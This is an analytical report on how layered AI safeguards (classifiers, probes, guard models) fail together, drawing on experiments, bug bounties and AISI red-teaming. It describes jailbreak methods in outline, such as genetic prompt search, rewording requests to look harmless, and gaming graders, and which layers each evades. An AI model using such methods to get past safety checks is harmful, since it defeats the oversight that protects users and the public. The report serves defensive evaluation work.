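Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the two rates can be multiplied, and 1% of attacks get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this multiplication as the claim behind layering, and notes that it depends on independence. Independence means that an attack that fools the input classifier is no more likely than any other to fool the output classifier. In practice, a well-disguised request may fool both, so more than 1% of attacks may get past them.

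Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of attacks that the two layers miss, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The share that both layers miss is then:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

This formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is the amount by which their joint probability exceeds *p*₁*p*₂, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). When both layers miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

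| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | about 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still stops 45% of the attacks that get past the first, so it is probably worth having. But a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the combined failure rate by a factor of more than five.

### Why separately built layers miss the same attacks

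Engineers met this problem in backup components long before chatbots had safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recall an early hope that separate teams could write versions of a program that would fail independently. If two such versions each failed once in a thousand uses, a system that needed only one to work would fail once in a million. Experiments found that the versions' failures were quite strongly correlated, although the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

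Inputs that are hard for every version are enough to cause this, as Littlewood and Strigini show with two intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks on a computer network. For any particular attack *x*, detector A has a probability *θ*_A(*x*) of missing it and detector B has a probability *θ*_B(*x*). Even if their errors on that attack are independent, the chance that both miss the next attack is:

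*Q*_A*Q*_B + cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B).

Here *Q*_A and *Q*_B are the average miss rates, and the covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks.

Suppose that 90% of attacks are ordinary and each safeguard layer misses 3% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 73% of those. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks on average. Two layers together miss 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.73², or about 5.4%. A third layer of the same kind would reduce this only to 3.9%, whereas multiplying three miss rates of 10% gives 0.1%.

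Layers can also fail together through common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several components at once. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the 13 root servers of the Internet's address system. Placing them in different parts of the world protects well against fires and floods, but not against a back door in software they all run. In a safeguard stack, a common cause might be a gap in the written rules that a developer used to train both the model and its classifiers.

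The best remedy is to make each layer strong where the others are weak, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity. Suppose attackers either disguise a request or split it across several messages. Layer A misses 1% of disguised requests and 19% of split ones, and layer B does the reverse. If half the attacks are of each type, each layer alone misses 10% of attacks. Together they miss at most 1%, whatever mix of the two types attackers choose, because one of the layers catches 99% of each type. If their errors within each type are independent, together they miss 0.19%.

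A developer who knew only the two averages could not tell this excellent pair from two layers that miss exactly the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack. They also warn that the two detectors that perform best individually may not make the best pair.

### An experiment with seven layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested these ideas on a stack of seven layers. They mainly used Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model from 2023 with weak trained refusals, and repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more readily. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran each attack three times with different random starting points. The attacks adapted to the layer or stack being tested.

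One kind of attack was a genetic search, which repeatedly varies a population of prompts and keeps the most promising. In the other, a language model revised its own prompt based on the target's reply. The table shows results on Vicuna with one layer switched on at a time. The last column comes from 100 harmless requests on subjects similar to those of the harmful requests.

| Layer | How it works | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, attacker model | False refusals |
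|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Fixed instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activations at an early stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the activations halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | Looks for text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
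| Perturbation aggregator | Takes a vote over slightly altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier for prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "failing together" can mean several things, and that each requires a different test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Are the same requests vulnerable? | Attack each layer separately with prompts made for it, then compare which requests succeeded |
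| Does the same prompt pass both layers? | Send identical prompts to every layer |
| How often does the whole stack fail? | Attack all the layers at once |

The composition formula applies to the same prompt at every layer. A poisoner might get a request past the likelihood filter with one prompt and past the guard model with another. The request is then vulnerable at both layers, but the stack still blocks both prompts if neither passes both layers. Of these tests, only attacking the whole stack directly measures its residual failure rate.

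#### Correlation without any safeguards

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each layer separately, the same requests tended to succeed, but this isn't good evidence that the layers share weaknesses. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated attacks on Vicuna with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs of layers exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, and the correlations between the Vicuna runs varied by more than that, from 0.56 to 0.66.

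Most of the correlation came from some requests succeeding more easily than others. If a model always complied with 74 requests and never with the other 26, any two layers that did nothing would have a correlation of 1, because they would let through the same 74. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded on the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model that gave each request its own level of difficulty, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation.

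The experiment found no evidence that any particular pair of mechanisms shares a blind spot, so it gives a developer little help in choosing which layers to combine. This doesn't mean the layers are independent, and the risk from requests that defeat every layer is real whatever the reason.

The guard model's correlations with the other layers were much lower, from 0.01 to 0.11, but two layers with very different failure rates cannot have a high correlation. If *p*₁ is the smaller rate and *p*₂ the larger, the maximum is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))). For the guard at 3% and the likelihood filter at 72%, the maximum is 0.11, which is also what Alotaibi and Ahmed measured. Almost all of the few requests that got past the guard therefore also got past the filter.

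#### Identical prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed then sent the same 800 prompts to every layer. The guard blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30, the token-anomaly statistic seven, and the likelihood filter and early-layer probe none.

The filter and the early-layer probe therefore had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither was doing anything, but someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that they had the same weakness. Comparing each layer with the unprotected model on the same prompts avoids this mistake. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this test only once, so they could not judge its random variation.

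#### Attacking the whole stack

The next table compares the whole stack's failure rate under the genetic search with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction is the share of requests that got past every layer when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the layers one at a time.

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
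| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six-layer stack failed on 57% of requests, more than the predicted 47%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.0018). That prediction already allows for some requests being vulnerable at every layer. Multiplying the six layers' separate failure rates, which assumes they fail independently, would have given only about 14%.

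Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but much of it may come from chance in the search. If two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict a 67% failure rate for two layers that did nothing, when the actual rate would be 74%. The results for the two probes are very close to this, with 67% predicted and 75% measured.

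Whatever the cause, the prediction was too optimistic in every comparison large enough to test it. McKenzie and colleagues found with their test pipeline that attacks designed for a complete stack of safeguards can make the gap between predicted and actual performance much wider.

#### When the attacker changes

The guard model cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%, which makes it look like the only layer worth keeping under that attack. But it let through 19% of the attacker model's attacks, even though the attacker model tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard could recognise the genetic search's prompts as jailbreaks, while the attacker model reworded requests so that they looked harmless.

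They add that the guard still stopped 81% of the second kind of attack. But most of those attempts would have failed without the guard, since only 22% succeeded on the unprotected model. The refusal-priming prompt was the best layer against the attacker model, letting through 7%, although it was useless against the genetic search.

This is a good argument for having both layers, and it also shows the risk of choosing layers based on one attack. A developer who had used only the genetic search would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt. The seven-layer stack's 2.3% failure rate was also measured with the genetic search, so it is weak evidence of how the stack would perform against other attackers.

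#### False refusals in the assembled stack

Any layer in this stack can block a request, so false refusals accumulate. If two layers each refuse 10% of harmless requests, together they refuse 19% when their errors are independent and only 10% when they always refuse the same requests. Correlation between layers therefore makes a stack less frustrating to use, though it also makes it less secure.

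When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven layers separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused, and the result was the same in all three repetitions. The natural explanation is that the layers interact. The priming prompt and the aggregator both change what the model receives, so the model may refuse a request with both changes that it would have accepted with either one alone.

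The assembled stack refused 398 of 400 other harmless requests from a public collection for testing false refusals. It would almost certainly refuse the pharmacy student's question about captopril. The six-layer stack without the guard made an even worse trade-off, refusing 82% of the matched harmless requests while still failing to stop 57% of attacks.

Poor calibration is partly the cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable thresholds so that each layer blocked about 1% of a general collection of 805 instructions. At the same threshold, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. A developer who tuned the layers together on the kinds of requests users send could probably do much better.

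#### How the grader affected the results

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked the grading unusually carefully. When they sent the same answer twice to their grader, a language model, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. If two layers return identical answers, such changes look like differences between the layers. They therefore had the grader judge each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict wherever that answer appeared.

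The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A second model judged 167 of these to be successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the genetic search's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most layers. A grader that has itself been trained to refuse is most likely to do so when an answer is harmful, so refusals need a separate count.

One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, chosen to include the hardest cases, without seeing the automated verdicts. On the answers that had split the grader's five votes, the researcher agreed with its majority verdict 56% of the time, no better than chance. The researcher counted 494 successful attacks in the whole sample, while the automated graders counted 402. The published failure rates may therefore be somewhat low.

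These errors do not explain the main findings. Using the human labels where they existed raised measured attack success by at most 6 percentage points for any layer and lowered the control correlation from 0.62 to 0.59. With these labels, no pair that excluded the guard exceeded the control. Two separate gradings of the same answers had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the variation between repeated attacks came from the attack itself.

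### A more cautious model

Llama 2 was harder to attack. Without safeguards, the genetic search succeeded on only 15% of requests. With all seven layers, none of the 300 attacks succeeded. But the stack also refused all 100 of the matched harmless requests and all 400 from the other collection, so these results don't show that it could distinguish attacks from harmless requests.

The six layers without the guard failed 6.3% of the time, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests. Separate tests also underestimated the failure rate on Vicuna. Here, however, the best single layer failed 5.3% of the time on its own, so adding the other five brought no measurable benefit.

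The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A high block rate is therefore weak evidence of protection unless the tester also knows what the model would have done without the layer.

Successful attacks on Llama 2 were too rare to measure correlations well. The three comparisons of repeated attacks on the unprotected model gave correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two repetitions, no pair of layers appeared to exceed the control, but that conclusion no longer held after the third. This problem would be worse with a strong commercial stack, where testers might see only one or two failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works best on weak safeguards and that measuring strong ones is an open problem.

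### Evidence that layers can complement each other

Layering had some benefit in this experiment. The priming prompt and the guard were each strong against a different attack, and Vicuna's failure rate was 57% with the six weaker layers together, compared with 65% with the best of them alone. The experiment also covered only one stack, single-message attacks and two small models from 2023. Several layers had almost no effect at their chosen thresholds, so combining them could add little. The early-layer probe was better at distinguishing two collections of harmless text from each other than at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

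Developers of commercial systems have found better combinations. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. Scores from the probe and the smaller classifier had a lower rank correlation than scores from the two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the smaller classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. It also let through fewer than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute.

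This probe used activations from every layer of the network. Cunningham and colleagues found that it became less accurate when they used fewer layers, which may partly explain why the single-layer probes on Vicuna did so badly.

Their system also combines the layers differently, by averaging the two scores and then applying one threshold. Averaging cancels some of each layer's errors, so the system can catch more attacks without refusing more harmless requests. In the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed built, any layer could refuse a request on its own, so each extra layer could add refusals.

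The comparison has weaknesses too. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the average using the same exchanges they reported results on, although equal weights worked nearly as well. The attacks came from a stored collection, so nobody had designed them to defeat this combination. Human red teamers later attacked a similar system directly.

Google DeepMind reports a similar benefit in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination missed fewer harmful inputs than the language model alone, even though it used the language model less than 10% of the time. The company says this research informed the probes it now uses in production against cyber misuse.

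#### Different mechanisms and different companies

How different do two layers have to be? In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied safeguards for AI agents, which can run commands and change files. A set of fixed rules or a language model judge can block an agent's action before it runs. Yang tested both on 560 actions that they should block.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
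|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges had a correlation of about 0.43 and missed almost five times as many actions together as would be expected if their misses were independent. The misses of the rules and the judge were very close to independent, though seven joint misses are too few to establish independence.

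Reliability engineers usually describe common-cause failure with a beta factor, the probability that a cause which disables one component also disables the others. Yang instead calculates how many independent layers would give the measured result. Pairs of judges equalled about 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge equalled 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with one from OpenAI or Anthropic still gave the equivalent of only 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

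Improving one layer may also fail to improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth. But the new rules caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. A developer who reported only the rule layer's miss rate would have reported an improvement that made no difference to the stack.

Yang also developed the rule system, and most of the test actions came from the same project. On a collection of risky code from another team, the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. On unfamiliar cloud and database actions, the rules missed 53%, so even if their failures had been independent of the judge's, they would have let through about half of what the judge missed. No one adapted an attack to these safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of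 them matches, and then only has to get it past the judge.

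## Human red teams and bug bounties

Stored attacks and search programs cover only the kinds of attack that someone has built into them. A person can notice which messages a safeguard stack blocks, guess why, and try something new, so developers also pay people to attack their systems. Some hire specialists, and some run a bug bounty, a scheme from software security in which outsiders earn rewards for reporting flaws.

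### How a bounty works

For the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, Anthropic recruited participants through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and ethical judgment. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. They ranged from professional red teamers and university professors to newcomers.

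The participants had to get answers to ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that a model without safeguards tends to include when answering the same question. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for unguarded answers.

This kind of grading measures detail better than it measures accuracy, and some jailbreaks make a model worse at science. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other; guessing would give about 25%. An answer obtained this way could include most of the points on the grader's list and still contain a mistake that ruins the procedure.

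The number of successful attacks depends heavily on how success is defined. In a month-long public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). This 3.4% success rate is well over a thousand times the rates found in Anthropic's bounties. But in the competition, success meant getting an AI agent to do any one of 44 harmful things, whereas Anthropic was looking for a single method that worked on nearly every question.

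#### Payment, access and effort

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack answered. The best reports often gained points by eliciting very long answers or rewording questions until they sounded harmless, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mostly found weaknesses in the grading. Participants had no financial reason to extract more than half of the detail an unguarded model would give.

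The bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Someone who could reliably break the system might well have had better-paid work. Finding nothing at this rate of pay is therefore weaker evidence that the system can resist a well-funded attacker than that it can resist a curious amateur.

The participants had an easier task than a real attacker because of their access. Anthropic explained the system's architecture to them, and for most of the programme they could resubmit an attack one more time after learning which answers had passed. A real attacker seeking to poison someone would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked.

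Recording effort is hard. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short periods, counted each period in which a participant used the system, and calibrated the totals against participants' self-reported hours. They estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours uses the cautious, lower end of that range. They note that self-reports could make the estimate too high. The central estimate is equivalent to about 26 hours per active participant.

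### From no universal jailbreak to one

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as an unguarded model, no report contained answers to more than five. The most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports.

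The questions varied a lot in difficulty. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. An attack is universal only if it also works on the hardest question, so replacing one or two questions could change the number of universal attacks from zero to several.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the queries from the same bounty against several configurations. With trained refusals alone, 14% of the queries obtained an answer that passed, compared with 0.5% when both classifiers were on. A model with no safety training gave such answers to only 16%, probably because participants had changed the questions' meaning to get them past the classifiers.

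The prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it far too strict to use in a product. The bounty therefore mainly showed that classifiers could resist this group of attackers if false refusals didn't matter.

Anthropic followed it with a public challenge in February 2025, which had eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A five-day challenge would have led Anthropic to report that the system held.

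Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of the challenge. The money may have attracted better attackers, or the existing ones may have needed more time. The results don't show how much each contributed.

Chance could easily account for the difference between finding one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours and finding none in the earlier 4,720 hours. If attackers found one per 3,700 hours on average, 4,720 hours would produce none about 28% of the time. The 3,700 hours also cover only the 339 people who answered at least one question. Including all 13,960 users raises the total to more than 10,000 hours for the same single universal jailbreak.

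### Four versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues report the largest published comparison of this kind. They ran bug bounties on four systems. The first was their implementation of the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers. The second was the exchange classifier, which reads the conversation and the answer together. The third was a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. The fourth was a production-grade system that uses the linear probe for screening.

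Each bounty had eight target questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Their main measure is the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The table's intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method to the published counts.

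| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

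The last system's rate is about a quarter of the first's, but their intervals overlap across most of their range. A direct comparison is more informative than checking for overlap. Together, the two bounties produced 14 vulnerabilities. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 would have a 198/(695 + 198), or 22%, chance of coming from the last system's bounty. The chance that at most one of them would do so is:

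0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

A difference this large in the expected direction would appear about 15% of the time without any real improvement. The main problem is that the last bounty was fairly short. If it had run for 695,000 queries with the same rate of discovery, participants would have found three or four vulnerabilities, and a split of 13 to 4 would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time.

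The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. By the same calculation, a difference at least this large from the original system's 13 in 695,000 would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that the redesign helped, though a favourable grouping is easy to find after seeing the results.

The oldest system refused the most production traffic and had the highest vulnerability rate, so its successors did not become more robust by refusing more. The production-grade system needed only 3.5% of the older system's computation. However, it refused slightly more traffic than the cascade, so some of its apparent advantage could come from a stricter threshold.

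#### Why the intervals are too narrow

The Poisson calculation assumes independent queries, but a tester may send thousands while developing one attack and then submit several versions of it. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system came from only five people who each found a similar number, the interval would be closer to one based on five independent events, about 0.006 to 0.044 per thousand queries. The p-values above would also be larger in that case.

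The model behind the classifiers also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first bounty to Opus 4 in the next two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little because the earlier research found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by running the same bounty on the same classifier with two different models.

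Anthropic also changed the rules before the cascade's bounty. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading lists, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped attackers, so the rates may understate how good the newer systems are. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so someone with answers to six of the eight had less reason to submit a report, even though it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

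Even the number of queries depends on which users the researchers include. To exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. A stricter classifier would put more users above that threshold and add their queries to the total, lowering the vulnerability rate even if participants found exactly the same attacks.

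### What the bounty missed

In the bug bounty on the cascade, no jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

If the 569,000 queries had been a random sample of all attacks, the rule of three would put the rate of such jailbreaks below about one per 190,000 queries. The experts' discovery shows that this calculation applies only to the participants, with their tools and the time they were willing to spend, and that more capable attackers were not among them. Running the same bounty for longer might not have fixed this.

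The footnote is also a reason for caution about the production-grade system. No participant got that system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, whereas four attacks on the oldest system did. But the cascade's bounty was almost three times as large, and its participants still missed universal jailbreaks that experts could find. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for testing various versions of the classifiers, but don't give each group's results for each version. The production-grade system's bounty shows at most that participants found the system difficult to break in about 198,000 queries, and doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks.

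### How long an expert needs

AISI measures how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak when its specialists attack a system with the developer's cooperation. They look for a jailbreak that extracts prohibited information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it, so an attack that badly damages the model's abilities should not count.

By December 2025, AISI's red teamers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but the time they needed varied widely. Recording only whether they found one would miss this difference. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. In tests on biological misuse, an expert broke one in 10 minutes by finding and using a publicly known weakness. The other took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

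The ratio of 40 is very imprecise. If each time comes from a single search, and an expert has the same chance of success every hour, the 95% interval for the true ratio is about 1 to 1,600. The need for a new attack is better evidence of improvement than the ratio, because it means the publicly available methods the team tried had stopped working.

The comparison doesn't describe the whole industry either. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. In his talk, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that it took five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but 10 minutes to get past those against other harmful content. This 30-fold difference between subjects is nearly as large as the one between the two systems. He also said that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed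 ones. Their users can easily remove trained refusals and switch off any separate classifier.

More capable models were not reliably safer either. Using attacks from the Gray Swan competition, AISI found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

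#### Results from 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to a New York Times report on a visit to the team that spring, carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a chatbot refused the team's questions about anthrax until a custom algorithm had sent it thousands of automated prompts.

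The same report says the team got past the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including those that required the model to act over several turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

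Six hours is close to the seven-hour figure from 2025, but the two don't form a trend because the older figure is for biology, which developers had defended most heavily, and the newer one is for hacking. The red team may also have had better tools in 2026, in which case the same number of hours would represent a stronger attack.

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's July 2026 safety documentation. AISI developed some of them within hours, with extensive "grey-box" access, meaning it knew more about the system than an ordinary user would.

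FAR.AI's leaderboard, by contrast, reports no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol from 1,500 automated attacks. Both results can be correct, because AISI's experts had privileged access and could adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI's program combined known techniques without learning from the model's replies. OpenAI may also have fixed some of what AISI found before FAR.AI began. The comparison is still a strong reason not to treat the leaderboard's zero as an estimate of what experts can do.

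### Choosing between time and rate

Time to failure is easier to relate to a threat model than a rate per query. A developer can ask whether a likely attacker has seven hours and the necessary skill, but it is hard to know what 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries means for any particular person. Time to failure also still distinguishes between systems after experts have broken all of them. However, it depends heavily on who did the search, and a few expert searches show little about how much that time varies between attackers.

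Ignoring unsuccessful searches can also make a system look weaker than it is. Suppose ten experts attack the same system. One succeeds after 30 hours and the other nine give up after 100 hours each. The average time to success is 30 hours if only successful searches count, but the group worked 930 hours for one success. If the chance of success per hour is constant, 930 hours is also the best estimate of the average time needed to break the system. Leaving out the nine unsuccessful experts therefore makes the system look about thirty times weaker.

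Cunningham and colleagues report that in the bounty for the production-grade system, the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. With only one discovery, the 95% interval for the discovery rate runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

Average discovery times can even reverse the ranking. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, slightly longer than the production-grade system's 30. The production-grade system had the longest minimum discovery time, but that measure tends to favor a system with only one discovery, since the shortest of 13 discovery times is likely to be shorter than a single one. Cunningham and colleagues sensibly prefer the rate per query, since the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

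A better record would include every search, with its duration and whether it succeeded. If an expert stops after 100 hours without succeeding, the search time is recorded as "more than 100 hours", and standard statistical methods can combine such incomplete times with complete ones. But these methods assume that people do not stop for reasons related to their chance of success. A red teamer who gives up because the system seems unbreakable, or because a better-paid bounty has opened, may violate that assumption.

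#### What automation changes

Automation can make the same safeguards look weaker when measured by expert time and stronger when measured by vulnerabilities per query. Suppose a tester used to find a vulnerability after 40 hours and 4,000 queries. With a program that sends many variations of each idea, the same tester finds one after 20 hours and 100,000 queries. The safeguards now look half as strong by the first measure and 25 times stronger by the second.

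Testers should record the hours people spend on an attack, the number of queries and the cost of computation. A skilled person with little time cares most about hours, while someone who can download a finished tool cares mainly about what it costs to run. The number of queries matters because thousands of blocked messages give a developer many chances to notice the attack and close the account. An attack that takes six hours and 50 messages is probably more dangerous than one that takes two hours and 50,000 messages, at least against a service with good monitoring.

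Once someone finds a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating this work. AISI broke one system in 10 minutes because someone else had already discovered and published the weakness. Expert time mostly measures how long the first discovery takes, and a public jailbreak can make that figure irrelevant until the developer fixes the weakness.

#### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

A bug bounty can count only the flaws that people report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI think bounty programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release, much as reporting schemes do for ordinary software. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies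 about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks professionally, so he has relevant experience and a stake in improving how they are reported.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. Many of these companies sell products built on AI, so the figures may not describe the leading developers. But if a company has no reporting channel, a year with no reported jailbreaks is almost no evidence that its safeguards worked.

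## Evidence from deployed systems

Releasing a model exposes its safeguard stack to far more people than any red team could include. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour trying to break its safeguards, that would total 2,000 hours. Some of these users would also want the harmful answer itself, a motive that no bounty can reproduce.

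However, the developer is much more likely to learn that a safeguard blocked a harmless request than that it missed a harmful one. When a classifier wrongly blocks the pharmacy student, she knows it and may complain. The poisoner who gets a working procedure has good reason to keep quiet, and if every layer missed the exchange, the developer's records don't mark it as a failure. A year without reported failures could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody noticed when they failed.

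### The Claude Fable 5 case

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The two differ in their safeguards, so Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards at length. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, none of whom found a universal jailbreak.

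In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. But AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that AISI had a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a discovery are still consistent with a rate as high as about one universal jailbreak every 330 hours, even among testers no better than the bounty's participants.

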